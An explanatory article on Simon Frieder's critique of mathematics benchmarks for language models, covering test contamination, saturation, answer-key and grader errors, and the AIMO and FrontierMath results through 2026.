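# Simon Frieder's critique of mathematical benchmarks for AI: contamination, saturation and final-answer grading

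## Who Simon Frieder is and which benchmarks he criticises

Simon Frieder is a researcher in AI and mathematics who began this work in Oxford's computer science department and now manages the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO), a series of competitions for openly shared models. He studies benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule that AI developers use to compare models. For several years, most developers of large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) reported scores on the same two mathematics benchmarks from 2021, GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains high-school competition problems.

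Frieder and his co-authors think those scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help with real mathematics. They complain that test problems leak into training data, that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them, and that the scoring considers only the final answer. Frieder has published most of this critique with others, once with thirteen co-authors, so it is only partly his own.

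### Career and earlier papers

Simon Frieder holds separate degrees in mathematics and computer science, studied toward a PhD at Oxford, and founded Benchmarks & Baselines, a non-profit that tests language models on reasoning tasks. These details come from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a contest that Frieder advises.

Frieder's first widely read paper, *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023), appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Mathematicians rated the answers that two versions of ChatGPT, and later GPT-4, gave to questions up to graduate level. ChatGPT did best as a search engine for definitions and known facts. GPT-4 could also manage undergraduate mathematics, but it failed on graduate material. The team wrote that a student would do better on a graduate exam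 by copying from an average classmate than by using ChatGPT.

The later critique already appears here in outline. Frieder and colleagues noticed that developers had tested recent models such as Google's PaLM only on elementary problem sets, including GSM8K. They suspected this was because hardly anyone had built an advanced set in ordinary mathematical English. They also saw that MATH was convenient because each answer fits into a few characters, so a program can check it without checking the solution.

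*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023) explains to working mathematicians how the models work and what to use them for. It warns against asking for a whole proof at once. If a model has the same small, independent chance ε of making an error at each word, a proof of n words is error-free with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks exponentially with n. With one error per thousand words on average, a 1,000-word proof is error-free about 37% of the time and a 3,000-word proof about 5% of the time. Models of that period also rarely went back to correct a step they had written.

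In another of their examples, ChatGPT was asked for a function continuous at precisely one point. It gave x² everywhere except at zero, where the value jumps to 1, which is a function *dis*continuous at precisely one point. Frieder and colleagues thought this probably happened because the training text contains far more exercises asking for the second kind of function than the first. They recommended using models to search the literature, suggest ideas, look for mistakes in a draft and write proofs in rounds with a human, who should check everything. They also cautioned that language models were "currently" not on course to replace mathematicians. Part of their argument soon became outdated. Their calculation about compounding errors suits a model that writes straight through to the end, but it fits a reasoning model much less well. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through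 a long chain of steps before it answers, and it can go back and correct mistakes along the way.

Frieder then built a test of his own, *The IMO Small Challenge*, which the University of Oxford lists among his publications for May 2024. It is a small set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils.

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched AIMO in November 2023 with $10 million. Half of that goes to the first model to perform at the standard of an IMO gold medal in an approved competition, and there are smaller progress prizes for advances towards that standard. The aim is a model that anyone can download. XTX Markets' *AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members* (2024) names Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medallists, among the advisers.

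The first progress prize drew 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, and the winners received $131,072 in July 2024. For the second, the organisers promised 100 new problems at national olympiad level, according to an announcement quoted in Rute's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024). They meant the problems to be "AI hard", so that brute-force calculation and guessing would not be enough. The third, in 2026, attracted more than 4,000 teams, as Štefánik and colleagues report.

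This job is in some tension with Frieder's papers, because the contest he runs grades by final answer, a practice the papers criticise. One sample problem from the second competition describes a triangle and a circle and asks for the length of a segment. The length is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the contestant must submit m + n. The sum is of no interest to anyone studying the triangle, but it turns the answer into one whole number, which a program can check. The papers argue that collecting competition problems and checking only the answers is not enough to produce a useful assistant for mathematicians, but they do not call the practice worthless.

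Frieder gave two talks without co-authors in 2025. In May, in *A Roadmap for Math Copilots* (2025), he surveyed the tests that were missing and invited mathematicians to help build a new one called BeyondProof. Two months later, in *AIMO Remarks* (2025), he told a machine-learning workshop that open models were quickly catching up with proprietary ones wherever researchers agreed on the right benchmark. Without such agreement, he found that open and proprietary models had similar limitations. His remarks suggest that benchmarks steer research, because developers improve what they have agreed to score, so a badly chosen benchmark can misdirect that research as well as rank models misleadingly.

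### GSM8K and MATH

OpenAI had people write the problems of GSM8K by hand. There are about 8,500 of them, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. A problem in this style might read:

> A school buys 4 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each box. It gives 60 pencils to one class and divides the rest equally among 3 teachers. How many pencils does each teacher get?

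The solver multiplies 4 by 24 to get 96, subtracts 60 to get 36, and divides by 3 to get the reference answer, 12. A scoring program picks out the final number in the model's reply and awards the point only if that number is 12.

MATH is harder. Its 12,500 problems come from high-school mathematics competitions, with written solutions, and its makers sorted them into five levels of difficulty. A fairly easy problem of this kind would be:

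> How many positive integers less than 100 are multiples of 3 but not multiples of 4?

There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100. Eight of them are also multiples of 4 (the multiples of 12), which leaves 25. The model can write out any amount of reasoning, but it has to put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and the scoring program checks only what is in the box. A model would earn full marks if it wrote only a boxed 25, or if it made two counting errors that cancelled out.

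Such a test gives a developer little information. Vals AI, a company that tests models, drew 500 problems from MATH for its own version of the benchmark. In one of its published examples, a model adds 3 and 8 at the end of a worked solution and boxes 11, and the single word "INCORRECT" appears below.

### The argument of *Data for Mathematical Copilots*

Frieder, Bayer and colleagues give the fullest statement of the critique in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (December 2024). Their goal is a "mathematical copilot", a general assistant that a mathematician can talk to in ordinary language and use throughout a day's work, for tasks such as searching the literature, looking for a counterexample or proving a lemma. They contrast it with narrow systems such as AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems but requires its user to write them in a formal language.

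They argue that the existing datasets, for both training and testing, do not lead toward such an assistant. Nearly all of them record results, either as a question with its answer or as a theorem with its polished proof. Mathematicians spend much of their time on work that these datasets leave out. For instance, someone with a counting problem may work out the first few values by hand and then look up the sequence to see whether it has appeared elsewhere, but a textbook would print only the final theorem. The team therefore asks for data on such workflows and for "motivated proofs", a notion the mathematician George Pólya introduced in 1949 for proofs that explain where each step comes from. It also supplies a questionnaire for the makers of new mathematical datasets, so that users can see a dataset's limits before they rely on it.

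The paper announces four ways in which tests in ordinary language fall short, and then lists five.

Frieder and colleagues first criticise the range of difficulty that benchmarks cover. They distinguish two things that make mathematics hard, which are abstraction, meaning how many layers of definition a reader must absorb before the question makes sense, and the ingenuity of the proof. Olympiad problems need great ingenuity but little abstraction, since a schoolchild can understand the question, while algebraic geometry is highly abstract. GSM8K requires little of either, and MATH requires some ingenuity at its upper levels. Most of the datasets the team surveyed are at or below undergraduate level, while a few are so hard that models fail almost every problem. Neither kind helps a developer much in finding where a model starts to fail. The team wants datasets of graded difficulty to fill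 the gap, including graduate subjects such as functional analysis and partial differential equations.

The narrow range of question types receives nearly as much attention. Almost every test consists of textbook questions, each posed once, without background, and answered in a single reply. A mathematician might instead ask whether a proof constructs an object or only shows that it exists, or ask for a counterexample, the name of a half-remembered theorem, or a check of a proof with a gap in it. Many of these requests have no unique answer, so a program cannot check the replies against an answer key, which largely explains why benchmarks rarely include them.

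The team also criticises right-or-wrong marking, which shows that a model failed but not how. In 2024, no large dataset came with a reliable automatic way to grade arbitrary written proofs, and the team judged the models of the time too weak at mathematics to grade them. Their final complaint is contamination, which occurs when test problems or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. It becomes hard to prevent once a test is public.

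Frieder and colleagues grant that GSM8K and MATH are "indicative of LLMs' reasoning abilities" but in the same sentence call them "largely irrelevant to mathematical practice". A score on either benchmark can therefore be accurate and still reveal little about how well a model would handle mathematical practice. Contamination would make a score misleading even as a measure of school mathematics. The team raises it as a risk that developers had not ruled out for many models, and cites other researchers' evidence that several were already contaminated.

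"Largely irrelevant" is still a strong phrase, and the support for it comes from reading the problems and comparing them with what mathematicians do. That comparison is persuasive about content, but it leaves open whether models that do better on MATH also tend to be more useful to mathematicians. This could be true even if no mathematician ever meets a MATH problem at work. There is a hint of it in Frieder's own earlier research, where GPT-4, the stronger model on standard tests, was also clearly better than ChatGPT on the harder questions his team had put together. This defence of MATH weakens once every serious model scores near the top.

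A note on the first page sets out what the fourteen authors contributed. Frieder led the project, set its direction and wrote the paper with substantial help. Jonas Bayer assisted on formal mathematics, where a computer checks each proof, and Katherine Collins on the questionnaire. Gowers, a Fields medallist, contributed to the section on motivated proof with Jacob Loader. He put his name to the whole paper, but the note gives no reason to attribute the verdict on GSM8K and MATH to him in particular. He has kept working on motivated proof. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, a talk in Cambridge in March, Gowers (2026) described a funded project to collect proofs that make plain where their ideas come from. He sees the lack of such proofs as a problem for students learning to do research and for AI systems that train on the published literature.

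In the 2024 text, the team described the faults as current and hoped that others would fix them quickly. In the December 2025 revision, the team noted that scores had risen since then, while the tests and their scoring had changed less. The revision also reframes the critique around Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This makes the criticism more serious, because the 2024 sentence about irrelevance allowed a high score to be sound evidence of a limited skill. If developers are aiming at the score itself, it is weaker evidence even of that skill.

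## Contamination: test problems in the training data

A model that was trained on a test problem and its answer can get the problem right without being able to do the mathematics. Frieder and colleagues treat this as a risk that outsiders usually cannot rule out. Their reasoning has four steps, some better supported than others.

### How leaked problems go unnoticed

Contamination becomes a risk once someone publishes a dataset, because nobody then controls where the copies go. People discuss the problems on forums, reprint them in study guides and add them to new collections. MATH was exposed from the start because its competition problems and their solutions were already circulating.

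Developers then gather training text on an enormous scale, which includes the copies. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) gives an unusually exact count of one such overlap. The researchers tested a system on 135 problems from the 2022 to 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. Their training data came from DAPO, a public collection of competition problems, and 53 of the 135 test problems were in it. Two more overlapped with their validation data. Removing those 55 left only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

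The overlap did not obviously raise the scores. The better of the two systems averaged about 73% on the 2022 exams and 72% on the 2023 ones, compared with 81% for 2024, 70% for 2025 and 78% for the first exam of 2026. A system does not necessarily memorise a problem that appears once among thousands in its training data. However, this comparison is only a rough check, because the exams are harder in some years than in others.

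Frieder and colleagues found no information on whether the developers of several leading models, including GPT-4, had kept benchmark problems out of the training data. They were also uneasy about Alibaba's QwQ model, which scored above 90% on MATH. As of December 2024, they knew of no published test of QwQ for contamination.

Some developers did describe a check, among them the makers of Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and DeepSeekMath, but it was a crude one. They looked for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A developer picks a length, say ten, lists every ten-word run in the test problems, and deletes any training passage that contains one of them. This catches word-for-word copies. It fails when someone has reworded the problem. Take the earlier example of a school that buys 4 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 60 to one class and divides the rest among 3 teachers. A worksheet might contain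 this instead:

> Four trays of 24 seedlings each arrive at a nursery. The nursery sells 60 seedlings, and three gardeners split the rest evenly. How many does each gardener take?

The arithmetic steps and the answer, 12, are the same, but the two texts never share more than two words in a row. A filter that matched two-word runs would delete nearly all English text.

In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues, whose work Frieder and colleagues cite, deliberately trained a fairly small model on reworded test problems. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, they report that it reached roughly GPT-4's level on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, and that n-gram matching, the usual check, did not detect the contamination. The experiment was a worst case. It shows that a contaminated model can pass the check, but not how many models on the market were contaminated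 or by how much.

### Keeping part of the test hidden

To detect contamination, Frieder and colleagues suggest that whoever builds a large enough dataset should publish one part and keep the other private. They would then test each new open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on both parts. If a model does clearly better on the public part, it may have trained on those problems.

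Frieder and colleagues say the comparison works only if the public and hidden problems match in field of mathematics, range of difficulty and proof technique. If the hidden problems are harder, an uncontaminated model will look contaminated. If each hidden problem is a near copy of a public one, with only the names and numbers changed, a contaminated model could escape detection, because the method it memorised could work on both. Writing hidden problems is therefore slow, since each must be as hard as its public counterpart and need similar ideas without being essentially the same exercise. Other researchers had proposed generating new problems automatically, but they had tried this only on school mathematics, and Frieder and colleagues doubted that it would work far beyond that level.

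The hidden part also has to be large. Suppose a model gets 90% on the public part and 82% on the hidden part, with 500 problems in each. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the variation due to chance, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.0218,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is 3.7 times that. If the model were equally good at both parts, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 4,000 tries. With 50 problems in each part, the same percentages mean 45 right against 41. The standard error grows to 6.9 points and the gap is only 1.2 times as large, which happens by luck about one time in four. A 50-problem test would therefore miss quite serious contamination.

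The same system's score can also vary between runs. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes submitting one system 21 times to the third AIMO competition, which had 50 hidden problems. Its scores ranged from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3.

Nitarach's results also show why matching matters. One open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 8 of 10 problems in local testing and then 23 of the 50 hidden ones. Contamination is only one of several explanations for this drop from 80% to 46%, because nobody had matched the local problems to the hidden ones for difficulty, and ten problems is a very small sample.

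Frieder and colleagues caution that testing a model that runs only on a company's servers requires sending it the hidden problems, which the company may later use as training data. This is awkward because these are often the strongest models and the ones outsiders know least about. Hidden problems are safest with models that an examiner can download and run offline.

First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, avoids this by using each hidden problem only once. For the *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems that they had solved but not published, and the editors sent ten of them to AI systems through the companies' interfaces in early October. Within two weeks the editors had published the problems, the human solutions and the models' attempts, so it no longer mattered whether a company had kept a copy. The drawback is that First Proof needs new problems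 for every round, and about 30 expert referees to mark the answers.

### Tests with rewritten and newly written problems

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the best-known measurement of contamination in GSM8K in 2024, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and called the set GSM1k. They matched it to the original on features such as the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often humans got the problems right. This is close to what Frieder and colleagues recommend, except that the hidden part came three years after the public one.

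Some models did up to 13% worse on the new problems. Some model families did worse at nearly every size, which is hard to explain by chance. The strongest models of the time did only slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, usually a higher one if it has trained on that text. Models that gave GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to drop further on GSM1k, but the relationship was loose, and some models with large drops showed little sign of having seen the problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the full explanation. Public scores could also have been inflated without any leaked problems if developers collected training problems that closely resembled the benchmark, or tried several versions of a model and released the one with the best score.

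In *GSM-Symbolic*, also from 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to get 5,000 problems. Most models did worse on these variants than on the originals, though a model that understood how to solve a problem should do equally well on both. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. When the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, accuracy fell by as much as 65%.

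Frieder and colleagues took the result as a sign of the models' "limited reasoning capabilities", which is a different criticism from contamination. A model that has memorised the original problem will make mistakes when the numbers change, but so will one that has never seen the problem and is bad at arithmetic. Errors caused by the irrelevant remarks are even weaker evidence of contamination, because such remarks can also mislead a student who has never seen the test.

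These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and strong models no longer fail at school arithmetic. Štefánik and colleagues have since applied the template method to olympiad problems, including the triangle-and-circle problem from the second AIMO competition, which asks for m + n. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the original version on every attempt, but solved it on only 60% of attempts after a rewording that kept the meaning. On another problem, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% when the researchers added harmless typing errors. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fell from 60% to 10% on problem 057f8a from the second AIMO competition when they moved the same mathematics into a different setting.

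The researchers picked these cases to show that their alterations can work, so the results are not averages and don't show how often such failures happen. The largest drop, from 100% to 10%, came from removing information so that the problem had no solution. A model may fail there because it treats every question as having an answer, as most exam candidates do. Even so, the wording of a problem could make leading models fail in 2026.

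These examples come from the proposal for the contest that Frieder advises. Entrants must predict, partly from a model's internal workings, which of its correct answers will survive such changes. The contest's design closely resembles the hidden-part remedy. Half of its 180 problems are new, and the organisers planned to report results separately for published and unpublished problems. They reserved 30 problems from the AIMO team as a hidden test set, on which entrants' programs run offline.

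For olympiad-style questions, the strongest evidence of contamination comes from MathArena, a project that runs models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues used it to compare models' results on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, and the new AIME 2025. They used human results to correct for the difficulty of each exam, expecting a model to rank about as high among the 2024 contestants as among those of 2025. Most models did better than expected on the older exam, typically by 10% to 20%. QwQ's preview version did so by nearly 60%, so Frieder and colleagues had been right to be uneasy about that model.

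### The o3-preview experiment

Frieder's own competition produced some of the best evidence that contamination does not fully explain AI models' scores on mathematical benchmarks. In March 2025 his AIMO team ran o3-preview, a then unreleased OpenAI model, on 50 olympiad problems written for the second competition. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have trained on them. The team reported the results in a post on the prize's website, *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

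The model solved 43 of the 50 problems at the lowest level of computing power, 46 at the next and 47 at the highest. It also ranked its candidate answers, and when the team gave credit if either of the top two was right, the total rose to 50. Later accounts tend to report only the 50. Nitarach, for instance, writes that commercial models solved all 50 "with sufficient compute". With only one answer allowed per problem, the score would have been 47. The best open models scored 35 on the same problems, even though the team had given them stronger hardware than the competition allowed.

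Leaked answers cannot account for a score of 43, let alone 47. The model had surely seen many older olympiad problems and learned standard techniques from them, but human contestants prepare in the same way. The experiment does not show that the older scores were accurate, however, because a model can be good at new problems and still have an inflated score on old ones. This seems to have been true of most models in MathArena's comparison. Contamination distorted the comparison between models, sometimes badly, but their underlying ability was real and growing.

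The caveat from the 2024 paper also applied to the experiment. Once the 50 problems had passed through OpenAI's systems, they could no longer safely be used as a hidden test of that company's later models.

### Scores on new problems since then

The AIMO competitions avoid the difficulty because entrants submit a model, which the organisers run on hidden problems without outside services. The winners of the first competition, in 2024, solved 29 of 50 problems. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the second by solving 34 in five hours on four modest graphics processors, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. The team's score on the leaderboard problems had stopped improving in the last days, and the team moved into first place only on the final set.

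The organisers of the third competition, in 2026, set problems up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nitarach gives 46 as the top leaderboard score in April. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by an entrant from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reports that the final ranking then changed a good deal. Nobody reached the 47 needed for the overall prize of $1.5 million, so the winning score was 46 at most. Contamination is unlikely to explain the rise from 29, though the rise is not a clean measure of progress because the problems became harder and the hardware better.

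The organisers also published results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the third competition's 50 final problems. With 20 attempts at each problem, it found the right answer at least once on roughly 45 or 46 of them, and with 100 attempts on about 49. Answers could be any whole number from 0 to 99,999, so blind guessing would rarely succeed. It outperformed Nemotron-Cascade-2, a smaller open model, at every number of attempts the organisers tried, although the smaller model's developers had claimed gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad. Nitarach concludes that strength on one set of problems does not carry over to another. Training too closely on past olympiads could produce that pattern, but so could the difference in size.

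The olympiad sets six new problems each July. In 2025 the best AI results, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were 35 points out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote), scored full marks on the new problems, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models that officially took part in 2026. The olympiad's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It solved four problems completely and got one point on each of the other two.

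Research problems separated open and closed systems much more sharply. In its October 2026 round, First Proof (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the ten unpublished problems, and that ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several companies' models, solved 9. The one entrant based on an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved none, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. By the arithmetic above, ten problems are enough to distinguish a score of 9 from 0 but far too few to distinguish 9 from 7. No model could have memorised the solutions, because the mathematicians had not yet published them.

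## Saturation: when a test stops separating models

A benchmark can also stop separating models even if its problems never leaked. If the best models have learned to do the problems, their scores are accurate but too close to the maximum to show which model is better. In the o3-preview experiment, a model solved 47 of 50 unpublished olympiad problems, so a strong model can score near the maximum on an uncontaminated test at the first attempt.

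### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores cluster well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Their definition leaves out human performance because two models can both outperform people and still differ clearly from each other.

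To put a number on this, the team takes the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test of n problems, and divides the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. If the best model gets 97% on the 5,000 test problems of MATH and the fifth-best 96%, R is about 0.32 and the index is about 0.90, which is very high.

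The team replaced the n in the usual standard error formula with √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. With the usual formula, the same one-point gap is 2.7 standard errors and the index drops below 0.001. When the team tried the usual formula on its own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking changed little. The headline result, that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, therefore depends heavily on a judgement call about the formula, while the finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is safer.

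Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test problems private did little to prevent saturation. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but one would expect the result because a model can still get better at mathematics when it can't memorise the test problems. They add that if a saturated benchmark was a valid test, people can consider the task solved. That seems about right for the school arithmetic in GSM8K.

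### How quickly MATH filled up

When MATH appeared in 2021, the language models its makers tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. Frieder and colleagues cite a score of about 50% for an early version of Google's Gemini, which already solved almost everything in GSM8K. They cite 91% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had specialised for mathematics. By the MATH makers' comparison, a score above 90% put a model level with an olympiad gold medallist. Alibaba's QwQ, which anyone could download, soon reached a similar score.

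That was the position in December 2024. A year later, when Frieder and colleagues revised their paper, scores on tests like MATH were approaching saturation, according to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics. By January 2026, other researchers described GSM8K and MATH as already saturated.

Earlier tests had also saturated. The Mathematics Dataset, a 2019 collection of computer-generated exercises, separated models until 2023, when GPT-4 and Gemini passed 90%, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. In *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed*, a discussion by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker recalls that the arrival of reasoning models "suddenly" saturated some mathematics benchmarks. The speaker adds that GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, remained unsaturated for about two years despite the arrival of these models.

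### Errors in the answer key and the grader

A model that scores 91% on MATH still misses 450 of the 5,000 test problems, so a better model could score higher. But those problems can separate the two models only if they are sound, and as scores approach 100%, mistakes in the test account for a larger share of the apparent failures.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems on which leading models scored around 85%. A mathematician went through the whole collection twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for checking against an answer key, and called the result Omni-MATH-2.

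One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that the dataset does not include. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the automatic grader marked this wrong because the expected answer was 23. Other problems ask for a proof, but the answer key contains only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". On a problem that asks for an estimate, GPT-5 gave an answer that would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the original contest, and the grader gave it zero. If none of the tagged problems could earn a point, a perfect model would score 94.4%.

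Some errors favour the model. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in the question papers of a 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without the papers, yet GPT-5 got it right. It may have guessed or seen the papers in training.

Omni-Judge, the language model that Omni-MATH uses to decide whether a final answer matches the reference answer, also makes mistakes. Ballon and colleagues compared it with a stronger judge, GPT-5 mini, on the 4,181 untagged problems. The two judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%, which is a lot when the leading models fail only about 15% of the problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements. Excluding those caused by errors in the dataset, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case it rejected GPT-5's answer of n(n + 1)/3, rounded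 up, because the reference answer was written as the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. The two are equal; for n = 4, for example, both give 7.

Changing the judge also changed which of five models came first. On the hardest problems, one model's score differed by 12 points between the two judges, easily enough to hide a real difference between models. Humans checked only GPT-5's answers, and only where the judges disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake both judges made.

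A stronger judge doesn't help when the answer key is wrong. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is five times 17, and there are infinitely many others. GPT-5 gave the general solution, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key.

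Expert authors also make such mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the full set. Scores from before and after the update are not strictly comparable.

### Goodhart's law and the two axes of difficulty

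Frieder and colleagues attribute benchmark saturation partly to Goodhart's law. A model's score on MATH was once a by-product of the developer's work to improve the model. When buyers and journalists compare models by that score, developers have a reason to target it directly, and some ways of raising it do little to improve a model's general mathematical ability.

This need not involve cheating. MATH came with 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing, as Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains. Other researchers built OpenMathInstruct, a much larger collection of training examples, from GSM8K and MATH. A model that trains on such material gets a lot of practice at the kind of question it will face. It may become better at mathematics, but its score will probably rise faster than its ability to do anything else.

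Frieder and colleagues use their two measures of difficulty (abstraction and the ingenuity of the proof) to explain what a high score leaves out, since the law alone does not explain this.

The problem about boxes of pencils, in the style of GSM8K, is low on both abstraction and ingenuity. The problem about mn − 1 is also low on abstraction, because a schoolchild can understand it and check that (2, 1) works, but its solution is ingenious. In every solution, m² + n² is five times mn − 1. If n is 2, this gives m² − 10m + 9 = 0, so m is 1 or 9, and the small solution (1, 2) leads to the larger one (9, 2). The proof reverses this step, going from any solution to a smaller one until only the smallest cases are left.

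A standard exercise in graduate functional analysis is to show that every weakly convergent sequence in a Banach space is bounded. To understand it, a student needs to know about norms, completeness, the space of continuous linear functionals, and how those functionals define weak convergence. The proof itself is a few lines long and uses one well-known theorem, so the exercise requires fairly little ingenuity even though it is very abstract.

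GSM8K and MATH don't test how a model copes with layered definitions, so a model could score 100% on both without anyone learning whether it can handle them. The datasets of graded difficulty that Frieder and colleagues ask for would test this. They would also postpone saturation, because harder problems would remain after models mastered the easier ones, but they would not prevent it.

### Turning a mathematician's work into data

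Harder questions would still have the same question-and-answer format, so the team also asks for data on mathematicians' workflows. One of its examples, the "energy method" for differential equations, is simple enough to write out in full.

Suppose someone wants to know how fast a solution of the equation u′ = u − u³ can grow. The usual approach is to pick a quantity that tracks the size of the solution, work out how quickly it changes, and bound that rate. As a record, this might look as follows:

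| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equation | u′ = u − u³ |
| Quantity to track | E = u² |
| Its derivative | E′ = 2u·u′ = 2u² − 2u⁴ |
| Bound on the derivative | 2u² − 2u⁴ ≤ 2u² |
| Resulting inequality | E′ ≤ 2E |

Gronwall's lemma, a standard result, then implies that E grows no faster than e^(2t), so u grows no faster than e^t. A program can check the derivative, and an examiner can see whether a model chose a poor quantity or chose a good one and then made an algebra mistake. If the model had to give only the final bound, the examiner could not tell these two errors apart.

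The bound is correct but loose. Whenever u is larger than 1, the term −u³ pulls u back down, so a solution that starts at 2 never gets above 2. A mathematician would notice this and try something else. Frieder and colleagues want the data to support that kind of trial and error by letting the user or the model substitute a different quantity and have software rerun the remaining steps.

The team lists eight steps for constructing a Floer-theoretic invariant in topology, but concedes that this workflow would be very difficult to turn into data because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Much of this knowledge is also never published, so the team suggests transcribing lectures and seminars, and even recording conversations at conferences if the participants agree.

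The team's more modest proposal is a questionnaire for dataset makers, which it calls a mathematical datasheet. It asks whether a dataset contains only end results, who rated the difficulty and on what scale, which items were checked, and how many people checked them. If Omni-MATH's makers had answered the last two questions honestly, users would have been warned before they compared models on it. The questionnaire was one of the main proposals in the 2024 abstract, but the abstract of the December 2025 revision no longer mentions it.

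In May 2025 Frieder announced BeyondProof, a benchmark that was supposed to show the alternative in practice. So far there is no sign of a published dataset, results or any effect. In spring 2026 he updated datasets called PolyUniMath and B2-UniMath on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but nothing there connects them to BeyondProof.

In July 2025, Frieder observed that open models were catching up wherever researchers agreed on a benchmark. Goodhart's law would produce the same pattern, because open models could catch up in scores faster than in ability. Frieder also claimed that open and proprietary models had similar limitations where researchers had not agreed on a benchmark. By October 2026, this claim no longer fitted research proofs, as closed systems did far better in First Proof than the one entrant based on an open-weight model.

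### Harder tests and real research in 2026

FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and also calls the tier saturated.

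The harder test repeated the cycle faster. Scores on MATH took about three years to rise from 7% to 91%, while Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to saturated in fourteen months. Tier 4 has only about 43 problems, so a score of 97.6% means missing roughly one, and the tier can no longer show whether the next model is better.

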